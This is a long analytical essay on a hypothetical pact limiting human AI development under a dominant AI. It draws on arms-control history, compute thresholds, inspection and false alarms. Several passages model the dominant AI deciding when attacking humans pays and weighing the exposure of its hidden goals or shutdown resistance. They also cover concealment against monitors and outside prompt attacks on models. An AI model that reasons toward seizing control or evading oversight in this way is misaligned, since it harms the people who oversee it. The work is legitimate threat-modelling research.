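| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP buys after five years, in FLOP at the starting efficiency | Limit needed after five years to hold capability constant | Time until one home card could reach the lowered limit by running for a year |
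|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 5.2 years |
| 6 times | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁹ | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7.8 × 10³² | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 years |

At the slowest of these rates, it would take a little over six years for MIRI's strict limit to permit as much capability as Aguirre's does now. If the parties lowered the limit to prevent this, after five years it would be below 10²² FLOP, the level under which the draft leaves systems unsupervised. At a rate of six times a year, the limit would by then be below the roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP used for AlphaFold, and the promise would forbid such programs unless the parties had made an exception for them. The MIRI draft allows such exceptions, naming medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but somebody has to decide each one by looking at what the system does.

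The true rate is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to measure the gain directly by comparing models of similar capability from different years. Its results range from a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable because it has so few models to compare.

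Part of the disagreement may arise because the rate depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better methods help large runs far more than small ones. An earlier study estimated the total gain over about ten years at a factor of 22,000. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 2025 paper suggests the gain could be as little as a factor of 20, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

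This gives humans some hope that a falling limit would slow down before it reached home computers. If the best new methods work only at great scale, a rival that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today may never fit on a graphics card. But the finding is still weak evidence, because a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is so small that the home card in the table would finish it in under two minutes. For the promise, it matters whether the gains shrink at around 10²¹ FLOP, which is a hundred thousand times larger.

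Progress is also uneven over time. The same analysis attributes 72 per cent of the improvement it measured, counted in doublings, to the switch to the *transformer*, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. If the computation needed fell steadily, the parties would have time to renegotiate, but another invention of that size could make a safe limit unsafe within months of being published.

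In theory, the parties could stop the erosion by limiting *effective compute*, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses them. Heim and Koessler consider this a highly promising measure. Such a limit would keep its meaning as methods improved, but the parties would have to agree on how much they had improved. If one side thought efficiency grew 3 times a year and the other thought it grew 60 times, after five years their estimates of the same training run would differ by a factor of 3.2 million. The parties would also lose the main advantage of counting operations, which is that two honest people get the same answer.

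### Following the limit down to ordinary computers

If the parties keep lowering the limit on training, they also have to lower the limit on unmonitored hardware, or somebody could do a newly forbidden run on machines that nobody checks. If the limit were divided by three each year, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three.

Finding the hardware gets harder as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into separate jobs. Inspectors can keep watching chips they have already found, and shut a building down if in doubt. They can also track new chips, because so few factories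 make them. The search for hidden chips fails first, because a small cluster looks like ordinary equipment in an ordinary building.

Public records leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public sources, had located the buildings holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, and it could name the owners of many more chips than it could locate, but the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, remained unknown. A dominant AI would presumably search better than a research group using satellite pictures, but it would still have to look inside many more buildings each time the limit fell.

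Barnett writes that if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling computation. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. The promise's limit on computation would by then be close to a ban on computers.

They propose slowing the erosion by restricting research into more efficient general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for inspectors to interview. Barnett thinks some restriction of this kind is necessary for a halt to last more than a few months, but he warns that it would work far less well once AI could do the research itself. Restricting research also adds a second line to the promise, around ideas, which can't be measured in FLOP.

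### When the examiner is more capable than the examined

These difficulties are largely those of human examiners, and a dominant AI might overcome several of them. It might predict from a training plan what the finished model could do. It could find out how efficient training can be by working on the problem itself, instead of inferring a rate from a handful of old models. Mohseni suggests that concealment becomes harder to detect as AI grows more capable than its monitors. Here the monitor would be more capable than the AI it was examining, and if it detected concealment more than 80 per cent of the time, the AI in the earlier example would do better to be honest. A dominant AI also knows its own defences, so it could test directly whether a new system could get through them.

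If only one side gets better at measuring systems, the other still can't tell whether a system crosses the line. Suppose the dominant AI tells a group of hospitals that the drug-design model they are planning would cross it, and gives reasons that no human can follow. The hospitals can't tell whether the warning is correct, mistaken or self-serving. If they obey it anyway, the line has become "no dangerous AI" again, with the dominant AI deciding what counts as dangerous. The conditional promise would suffer most, because the AI could always claim, on evidence nobody else understood, that humans had broken the promise first.

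Humans could ask the AI for predictions they can check. Before each permitted training run, the AI might lodge a sealed forecast of how the new model would do on tests that humans can run themselves. A hundred accurate forecasts would be good evidence that the AI knew how to measure capability, but weaker evidence that it would report honestly on the one occasion when it gained by lying. The forecasts would also cover only permitted systems, while the disputes would be about systems that nobody was allowed to build.

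It would be safer for humans to use the AI's judgement only to widen what they may do. They could accept a published limit on computation, which they can count without the AI's help, and let the AI grant exceptions above it, much as the technical body in the MIRI draft may do. If the AI made a mistake or lied, humans would lose an exception but nothing the promise had guaranteed them.

That arrangement lasts only until better methods make the published limit unsafe and the dominant AI asks to lower it. Humans would reasonably want proof that training had become more efficient. The most convincing proof would be a demonstration they could repeat, in which a new method reached an old level of capability with a tenth of the computation. But such a demonstration would also teach them the method.

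## When permitted and prohibited work look the same

A demonstration that a limit is out of date is *dual use* if it also teaches people how to get round the limit. The term means that something can serve both permitted and prohibited ends, as almost every technology can to some degree. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that rockets carry satellites as well as warheads, and that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. States have still limited some dual-use technologies by treaty, and the reasons they failed with others bear on what a promise about AI could achieve.

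### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe trace the difference to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how much the two versions share in development, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish because it has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Drones are highly integrated because they do many jobs almost everywhere, while nuclear technology does only a few jobs in isolated places.

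Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and when integration is also high, a closer look reveals much more than whether the work is permitted. An inspector who checked a drone factory for armed models might also learn how the firm makes its power systems and where the country's other military drones are weak.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapon technologies on both properties. Five of them changed enough over time to count twice, which gave 29 episodes.

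| Combination | Episodes | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Agreements faced few problems with inspection | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Three led to agreements, with close inspection or a narrow ban | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Many led to agreements, which relied on spying or restricted inspection | Warships |
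| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Almost no agreements | Satellites after 1970 |

Harmless and hostile spacecraft became harder to tell apart over time. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an armed one, and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from orbit provided for no inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks between the superpowers on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless.

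Soviet missiles and space launchers became easier to tell apart over time. Early ones used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. The military then put its missiles in silos, while space launchers grew larger and stayed on open pads. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits without inspectors. These visible differences may explain the agreement, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes it to better spy satellites. A 1971 American intelligence estimate gives some support to the first explanation, because it distinguished the two programmes by differences in the rockets and their launch sites. Which explanation is right matters here because a dominant AI would have much better surveillance, but surveillance alone would not make permitted AI look different from a rival.

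The pattern is weaker evidence than 29 episodes might suggest, because only five fall in the worst group, and one of those, modern biotechnology, did produce a treaty. Biotechnology after 1953 had the same ratings as chemical technology. Both had military and civilian uses that were hard to tell apart, and both were little used by armed forces and widely used by industry. Vaynman and Volpe put them in different groups after examining whether military or commercial concerns had weighed more in each negotiation. Nobody could have predicted from the ratings alone which one would get a working inspection system.

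### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the worst group. They are separating military from civilian AI, whereas the promise has to separate permitted from prohibited AI, and both might be civilian. Their classification still seems right for general models. A harmless model's file looks much like a dangerous one's, and both come from the same kind of chips, training and text. A rival AI needs no distinctive structure like a missile silo, and a short program can turn a tool into an agent. General models are also highly integrated, since the same one may serve a hospital, a bank and an army, and another copy costs almost nothing to make.

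Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, is slightly more hopeful about computing power. He places it between missiles and biotechnology, because a cluster of thousands of chips is a conspicuous industrial site. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and intelligence work. A dominant AI could detect a large training run without knowing what it was for. A line based on the size of training runs would therefore be easier to apply than one based on their purpose.

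The 29 episodes can't show whether limits on chips would work, because the dataset leaves out components and means of production. Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They add that states have had little reason to limit them, so the absence of treaties is weak evidence that limits would fail.

Humans could also make permitted AI easier to recognise, as the move to silos did for missiles. For example, they might run medical models only on chips designed to run finished models and poorly suited to training new ones. A more drastic option is to ban the harmless version too. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the world wars could have avoided having to tell army lorries from civilian ones by banning all mechanised vehicles. That would also have deprived them of civilian lorries. Similarly, a ban on every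 large training run would remove the need to tell harmless runs from dangerous ones, but humans would lose the benefits of the harmless ones.

### What an inspection gives away

If the dominant AI can't tell from outside what a project is for, it will want to look inside. Coe and Vaynman argue that most arms control fails at this step, because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also show the inspecting side how to attack it.

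In their model, one state can arm in secret and another watches for it. Inspection has to be good enough that cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out their discount for delay, this requires

[λ + τ(1−λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*,

where λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the agreement that a cheat would lose, *G* is what successful arming would gain him compared with being punished, and *k* is what the attempt costs. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and λ is 10 per cent. The attempt is then worth 4, so it must have at least a 40 per cent chance of coming to light. Success would reveal it 10 per cent of the time, and inspectors would have to catch a third of the other attempts.

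Inspection must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions. If inspectors learned nothing except whether the other side was arming, such a level would always exist in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to limit the secrets that inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Daley wants AI chips to do something similar by producing cryptographic evidence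 of how much computing they had done without exposing the training method. He concedes that nobody knows whether a determined state could get around this.

### When the inspector is already stronger

Such leaks could help even a dominant AI. If it would already win a war 99 times in 100, a map of every human laboratory could raise its chances by at most one percentage point. But the map could also make the war much less destructive, which would weaken the humans' bargaining position.

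In the earlier example, war would destroy 5 per cent of the resources at stake, and the AI would leave humans up to 5.95 per cent rather than fight. Suppose inspections raise the AI's chance of winning to 99.5 per cent and let it strike so precisely that war would destroy only 0.5 per cent. It would then leave humans at most 1 − (0.995 × 0.995), or about 1 per cent. If it had agreed to leave them 3 per cent, it would now do better to attack. The shift in power that it would tolerate also falls, from 5.3 percentage points to 0.5, so inspections would turn some systems that were not rivals into rivals.

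Inspection also shortens the AI's response time, which lets humans build more. Whether humans gain overall depends on what the AI sees. A meter that reports a building's total computation mostly helps the AI notice a breach, whereas a plan of the building's power supply mostly helps it attack.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how a much weaker side may behave. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown from within, and, according to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence penetrated the teams inspecting Iraq for banned weapons. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspecting it would have exposed how he protected himself. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to this office and to his palaces. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman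 are convinced by the evidence against a common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. If they are right, a laboratory that refuses to admit a dominant AI's inspectors may be protecting something other than a rival.

The dominant AI might not need humans' permission to inspect their work. After the First World War, the Allies inspected defeated Germany, which had about 7,000 factories, many able to make both civilian and military goods. Vaynman and Volpe observe that Germany had little choice but to accept the exposure. Equally helpless humans could not block an agreement by refusing inspection, but they would still lose whatever protection secrecy had given them.

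A more capable inspector also learns more from the same information. Daley warns that even a series of bare compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. He concludes that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder, because the inspected side then withholds more. If the inspector were a dominant AI, humans might be unable to work out what it could learn from a table of electricity readings.

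### Lines drawn by purpose

Several treaties deal with dual use by prohibiting a purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents in types and quantities that no protective or other peaceful purpose can justify. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds only types and amounts consistent with it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Such wording is permissive, and it stays usable as technology changes because it covers newly invented poisons without amendment.

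The biological convention outlawed an entire class of weapon but included no inspections. The United States had given up its own biological weapons as militarily useless and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. But the Soviet Union invested heavily in a secret programme. Negotiations to add inspections failed in the early 2000s, partly because biotechnology companies wanted to protect their research.

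The chemical convention has done better. Its drafters backed the purpose test with lists that separate warfare agents with few peaceful uses from industrial chemicals such as chlorine. Inspectors can visit factories, but the owners may cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies accepted this more readily because governments already inspected them for safety. By July 2023 the members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

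The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members enrich uranium under inspection. States could accept close inspection because inspecting nuclear plants reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. But a member can lawfully get close to building a bomb and then leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

A purpose test seems to work best when an innocent purpose requires only a limited amount of something. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify having a few grams of nerve agent but not a hundred tonnes. Some AI work has similar limits. A group that declared research on protein shapes and used 10²⁴ FLOP would have to explain why it needed about 5,000 times as much as AlphaFold. The test fails for a general model, because the same training run could serve nearly any purpose the developer declared.

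States have also avoided the problem by banning only the use of a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using chemical and biological weapons but not making them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour for technologies such as AI, but admit that states could respond only after the damage was done. A dominant AI could hardly accept waiting that long to respond to a rival, since the rival's first hostile act might end its dominance.

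### Medicine, defence and control research

No treaty has had to separate these kinds of work for an AI's benefit, so we have to infer how the purpose test applies to them.

Narrow medical and scientific models are the easiest to permit, because an inspector can usually check their purpose, and that purpose limits how much computation they need. Companies would worry about their trade secrets, but less than they would with human inspectors if the dominant AI did the inspecting and had no interest in selling drugs. A general scientific assistant is much harder to permit based on its purpose. If it can plan experiments on cells, it can probably plan experiments on training methods too, and people could use it for that even if its maker only cared about medicine.

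Cyber defence can have an innocent purpose and still threaten the dominant AI. A hospital protecting its computers has to find their flaws before an attacker does. If the AI runs on the same operating system, the program that finds those flaws also finds a way into the AI. Humans could promise to report every flaw to the AI at once, but it would then know their weaknesses before they had repaired them. The AI could reduce the overlap by moving to its own software. Humans could also rely more on defences that reveal nothing about other people's systems, such as backups and disconnecting machines that don't need a network.

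Biological defence should worry the AI less, because a virus that infects people does not infect computers. Vaccines and better air filters make humans harder to kill, so the AI would lose more by attacking them, but they don't make humans more likely to displace it. An AI that meant to keep the bargain would have little reason to forbid this work, unless it involved a prohibited general model. Letting the AI inspect the work is more dangerous, since full access to vaccine research would show which diseases humans can't stop. Humans would have good reason to ask for a limit on the computation used and to keep the biology private.

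Research into how AI works and how to control it may be the hardest case. *Interpretability* researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a model do, and *control* researchers look for ways to use an AI safely even when nobody trusts it. Humans need both kinds of research to keep their permitted systems obedient. The dominant AI benefits too, because a permitted system that escaped human control might become a rival by itself. But a method that exposes one AI's hidden goals, or stops it from resisting shutdown, might also work on the dominant AI. It could also make a rival more reliable for the humans who planned to use it.

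The promise might divide research by the access it needs, permitting work on the inside of weak models and restricting the search for attacks that work from outside. Most interpretability research requires a model's internal numbers, so humans could not apply it to a dominant AI that kept its numbers secret. Research into messages that make a model misbehave needs no such access, and an attacker could try those messages on any AI that read them. This division would be less safe for the AI if humans had kept copies of the earlier models it grew from, because they could study those copies for inherited weaknesses.

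Humans often learn how a system fails by attacking it from outside, so a ban on all such tests would also leave them less able to tell whether their own models were safe. They could ask to keep testing models that the dominant AI had confirmed were unlike itself, but they would have to trust that confirmation.

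## How a vague line gets crossed by accident

Even if everyone who develops AI meant to keep the promise, somebody would probably break it. Two honest people can read the same words differently, and a developer can end up with a more capable system than she planned. Thousands of projects can add up to a large risk even if each one is very unlikely to go wrong. The dominant AI would then have to tell real breaches from false alarms, and a mistake could do humans more harm than a breach would have done to the AI.

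### Borderline cases

Suppose the promise forbids "any system capable enough to threaten the dominant AI", and a laboratory trains a model for 100 days. At the start, the model is a file of random numbers, which is plainly legal. One more minute of training makes no noticeable difference, so it seems that if the model is legal at one minute, it must still be legal at the next. But 100 days is 144,000 minutes, and anyone who applies this rule to each of them must conclude that the finished model is legal too, even if it could overthrow the dominant AI.

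This is a version of the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. In the ancient version, someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, and no single grain seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap. Engineers who only compared today's model with yesterday's might likewise never find a reason to stop.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in his 1994 book *Vagueness* that if you remove grains from a heap one at a time, there is an exact grain whose removal stops it being a heap, but nobody can know which. Many philosophers doubt that ordinary words have such exact boundaries, but his *margin-for-error principle* is useful here even if they don't. Under this principle, a person can know that a description fits a case only if the description also fits the cases she can't tell apart from that one. Otherwise she would be right by luck.

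Suppose the true boundary lies at 100 on some scale of capability, and neither side can tell apart two systems within 5 points of each other. Humans can then know that a system is legal only if it scores 95 or less. To know that they know this, they need another 5 points of margin, so the system must score 90 or less. They would want this extra assurance, and want to be sure the AI had it too, before building something that might provoke an attack. Some legal systems would therefore be too risky to build.

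A numerical limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP removes the paradox from the promise's wording, because one particular operation takes a training run over the limit. But computation is only a proxy for the threat a system poses, and it remains just as unclear whether a system trained with slightly less computation could threaten the dominant AI.

Treaties have the same problem. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately, although they concede that nobody can measure how often states comply. They blame many apparent breaches on unclear wording, which leaves a "zone of ambiguity" where honest governments can disagree. Other breaches happen because a government can't carry out what it promised. A state can easily stop its own nuclear tests, but to reduce sulphur dioxide it has to change what power stations and drivers do. A promise about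 AI would mostly resemble the sulphur dioxide case, because governments would make it but laboratories would have to keep it.

More detailed wording helps only up to a point. Chayes and Chayes observe that the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests filled two or three pages, while a later treaty on strategic missiles was the size of a telephone book. A long list of prohibitions suggests that anything missing from it is legal. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that attempts to remove ambiguity can make a treaty harder to apply to new technology. The Geneva Protocol has only about 350 words, and for five decades states kept reading it broadly enough to cover new weapons. Some vagueness could therefore make the line more stable, but it would also make it harder to tell whether an action crosses it.

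Careful private compliance may not reassure the other side either. In the 1980s the United States was developing missile defences in space under a treaty that prohibited testing their "components". A legal unit in the Defense Department checked every planned test against detailed internal rules, and usually found that the equipment was too weak to count as a component. Chayes and Chayes think the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but they doubt that the United States would have accepted such tests from the Soviet Union. The rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the features that made a test legal. Similarly, a laboratory that followed its own strict reading of the promise could appear to the dominant AI to be cheating.

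George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states usually comply with treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. When a treaty requires a real sacrifice, its members have more to gain by cheating, and enforcement matters more. The promise would require a very large sacrifice, so the good record of milder treaties is weak evidence that humans would keep it. Honest misreadings would still happen, but the AI would have more reason to suspect that a convenient one was deliberate.

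### Getting more than the builders planned

Clear wording doesn't help a developer who can't foresee what she will build. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models, which were absent in small models, present in large ones, and impossible to predict by extending the trend from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the answers. If a ten-digit answer earns a point only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump in the score. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent.

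The leap may matter for the promise even if Schaeffer is right. A ten-step attack on the dominant AI is also all or nothing if every step must work. His argument suggests developers might see such a leap coming by measuring each step separately, but they would have to know which steps to measure.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra in 2026 supports Scher and colleagues' view that developers can't confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their abilities are, and the highest level is Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

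OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the past few days. It confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that those flaws were in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

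OpenAI treats the Critical level as a reason for stronger safeguards, not as a ban, and it released Astra two days later with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities. If the promise had drawn its line at the same threshold, the company would have broken it without knowing, and would then have needed 25 days to be sure. The company had some warning, because in February it had treated another model as High, the level below. But a developer can know that a line is close without knowing which model will cross it. The definition also has borderline cases, because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

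Bomb designers have made similar mistakes despite having much better theory. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, describes an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that was more than twice as powerful as expected. The fallout covered a larger area than the designers had anticipated and gave radiation sickness to 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat.

### Many small risks

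Suppose humans run 10,000 AI projects a year, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the line by accident. The chance that at least one crosses it in a given year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Over five years the chance rises above 99 per cent, even though each developer could truthfully say that her own project was 99.99 per cent safe.

If every crossing made the dominant AI lose its position, the yearly risk it could tolerate in the earlier example would allow each of the 10,000 projects only about a 1 in a billion chance of crossing the line. Nobody could establish such a small risk from experience, because checking it would take billions of similar projects.

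The projects might also go wrong together. Suppose they belong to 100 groups of 100, and the projects in each group share a training method, so either all of them cross the line or none does. If each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing in a given year, the chance of any breach that year falls to about 1 per cent. But if a group did cross, the dominant AI would face 100 breaches at once, which could be much harder to stop than one.

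Another danger arises when several laboratories consider building the same system. Suppose the system is over the line, and each of ten laboratories has a 90 per cent chance of realising this. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance that at least one builds it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because the decision falls to whoever makes the most optimistic mistake. Humans could reduce the danger by requiring a majority of the ten to approve any doubtful project. If the laboratories' mistakes were independent, six or more would wrongly approve the system only about once in 7,000 cases.

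### False alarms

The dominant AI would presumably test human projects to catch these accidents. Suppose 1 project in 10,000 is over the line, and the test catches 99 per cent of such projects but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If the AI tests 10,000 projects, it can expect to flag about one real violation and 100 innocent projects. The chance that a flagged project is a real violation is

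(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 per cent.

Although the test classifies 99 per cent of projects correctly, 99 out of every 100 projects it flags are innocent, because innocent projects far outnumber those that cross the line.

This could be fatal for humans if the dominant AI's only response were to attack. In the earlier example, the AI would gain by attacking whenever it saw more than a 1 per cent chance that a human system would displace it. If every real violation were certain to displace it, a single flag would raise that chance to almost exactly 1 per cent. The AI would receive about 100 such flags a year, and with a slightly better test it would gain by attacking after any one of them, even though it knew that the flag was almost certainly false.

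More tests would help if their errors were independent. A project that failed two such tests would have about a 50 per cent chance of being a real violation, and one that failed three would have a 99 per cent chance. But if all three tests shared a flaw, the second and third might add almost no information.

American monitors shared a mistake of this kind when checking Soviet compliance with the treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the tremors, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attribute false claims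 of Soviet cheating to the failure to correct properly for this difference. Measuring the same tremors with more instruments would not have corrected the error.

Random error caused further false alarms. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, and so did about as many American tests when analysts measured them in the same way. A test at exactly the legal limit of 150 kilotons will measure too high about half the time. Statistical studies found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit, but in 1987 the Reagan administration reported a "likely violation". Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty so that nuclear testing could continue. A dominant AI that wanted a reason to end the bargain could use false alarms in the same way.

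The Office of Technology Assessment's main remedy for the error was to set off explosions of known size at each site and adjust the formula to fit. An AI that developed its tests on one family of models might similarly misjudge another family. Humans could give it sample models from each family, with abilities both sides had already agreed on, so it could correct its tests before relying on them.

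### Aiming below the limit

Developers can make accidents rarer by aiming well below the limit. How far below depends on how well they can predict what they will get. Suppose their predictions are right to within a factor of two 95 per cent of the time, and the errors, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve. A developer who aims exactly at the limit will exceed it half the time. If she aims at half the limit, she will exceed it about once in 40 attempts. To reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, she has to aim at 27 per cent of the limit, and for 1 in a billion, at 12 per cent.

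This allowance comes on top of the margin for the dominant AI's response time. If that margin set the limit at 59 per cent of a rival's level, as in the earlier example, developers who aimed at 27 per cent of the limit would be building at about 16 per cent of a rival's level. If they could predict capability to within a factor of 1.3, they could aim much closer to the limit, at 61 per cent of it. Large errors are probably more common than a bell curve predicts, so even these figures may be too high.

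The United States left no such allowance under the 150-kiloton treaty. In 1976 President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, set out its policy in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. American designers would plan tests of up to the full 150 kilotons, although both governments knew that designers could not predict the exact size of an explosion. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either side could demand consultations about them. Scowcroft told the American ambassador not to say how large a "slight" breach could be, which made it harder for anyone to treat this tolerance as a higher limit.

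The two governments could tolerate this because a test slightly over the limit gave neither of them a decisive advantage. The dominant AI could be equally tolerant only if the stated limit were far enough below the level at which a system becomes a rival. A system slightly over the limit would then be a mistake to correct, and the AI would have time to find out how the mistake had happened.

### Time to correct a mistake

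Under the missile agreements of 1972, the Soviet Union had to dismantle old launchers as it put new ones into submarines. By early 1976 it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records that the Soviet Union admitted this before the United States could raise it, and promised to finish by 1 June. It also agreed to an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then, and it kept both promises.

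A laboratory that discovered it had crossed the line could largely undo its mistake by reporting the system, suspending work on it and deleting it under inspection. It would be more likely to report itself if the promise guaranteed no punishment for prompt confession. But it could not undo the mistake if it had already published the system's weights.

The launcher case went through the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments created with a *Memorandum of Understanding* in December 1972. Each side appointed one commissioner. The commission dealt with suspected breaches and "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so one government could ask about something odd without accusing the other. It met in private. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the Senate committee that this let the sides clear up doubts before outsiders concluded that the agreements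 were collapsing.

In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building missile silos of an unfamiliar design. New launchers would have broken the agreement, but the Soviet side said the silos were control centres. American intelligence eventually agreed, and the United States closed the case in early 1977. If the United States had treated its first suspicion as proof, it might have abandoned the agreement over a false alarm.

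The commission had less success when the agreement was unclear. The 1972 text restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides had never agreed on what the word meant. When the Soviet Union deployed a larger missile, the SS-19, it broke no agreed rule, although the missile was heavy under a definition the United States had announced on its own. The commission could not settle the matter, and negotiators had to write a definition into the next treaty.

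Sometimes the sides could remove an ambiguity by giving up an innocent activity. In the 1970s, the United States suspected the Soviet Union of testing air-defence radar against long-range missiles, which the treaty prohibited. The Soviet Union denied this. In the Standing Consultative Commission (1985), both sides agreed to stop launching such missiles towards a test range while air-defence equipment was operating there. Laboratories could similarly agree never to run AI research agents on the machines they use for large training runs, even when this would be harmless.

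A commission for the promise would have to work much faster. The silo question took about four years. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double 12 times in that period, to about 4,000 times its starting level. A doubtful project would therefore have to pause automatically while the commission considered it. With 10,000 projects and 101 flags a year, pausing each flagged project for a month would take up less than 0.1% of all project time. The dominant AI could then inspect the project and demand changes, and close the laboratory only if the changes failed.

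OpenAI has chosen a mild first response to false alarms from Astra's safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the flagged action, while for programs that connect to Astra directly, the task stops. The user loses time but can start again.

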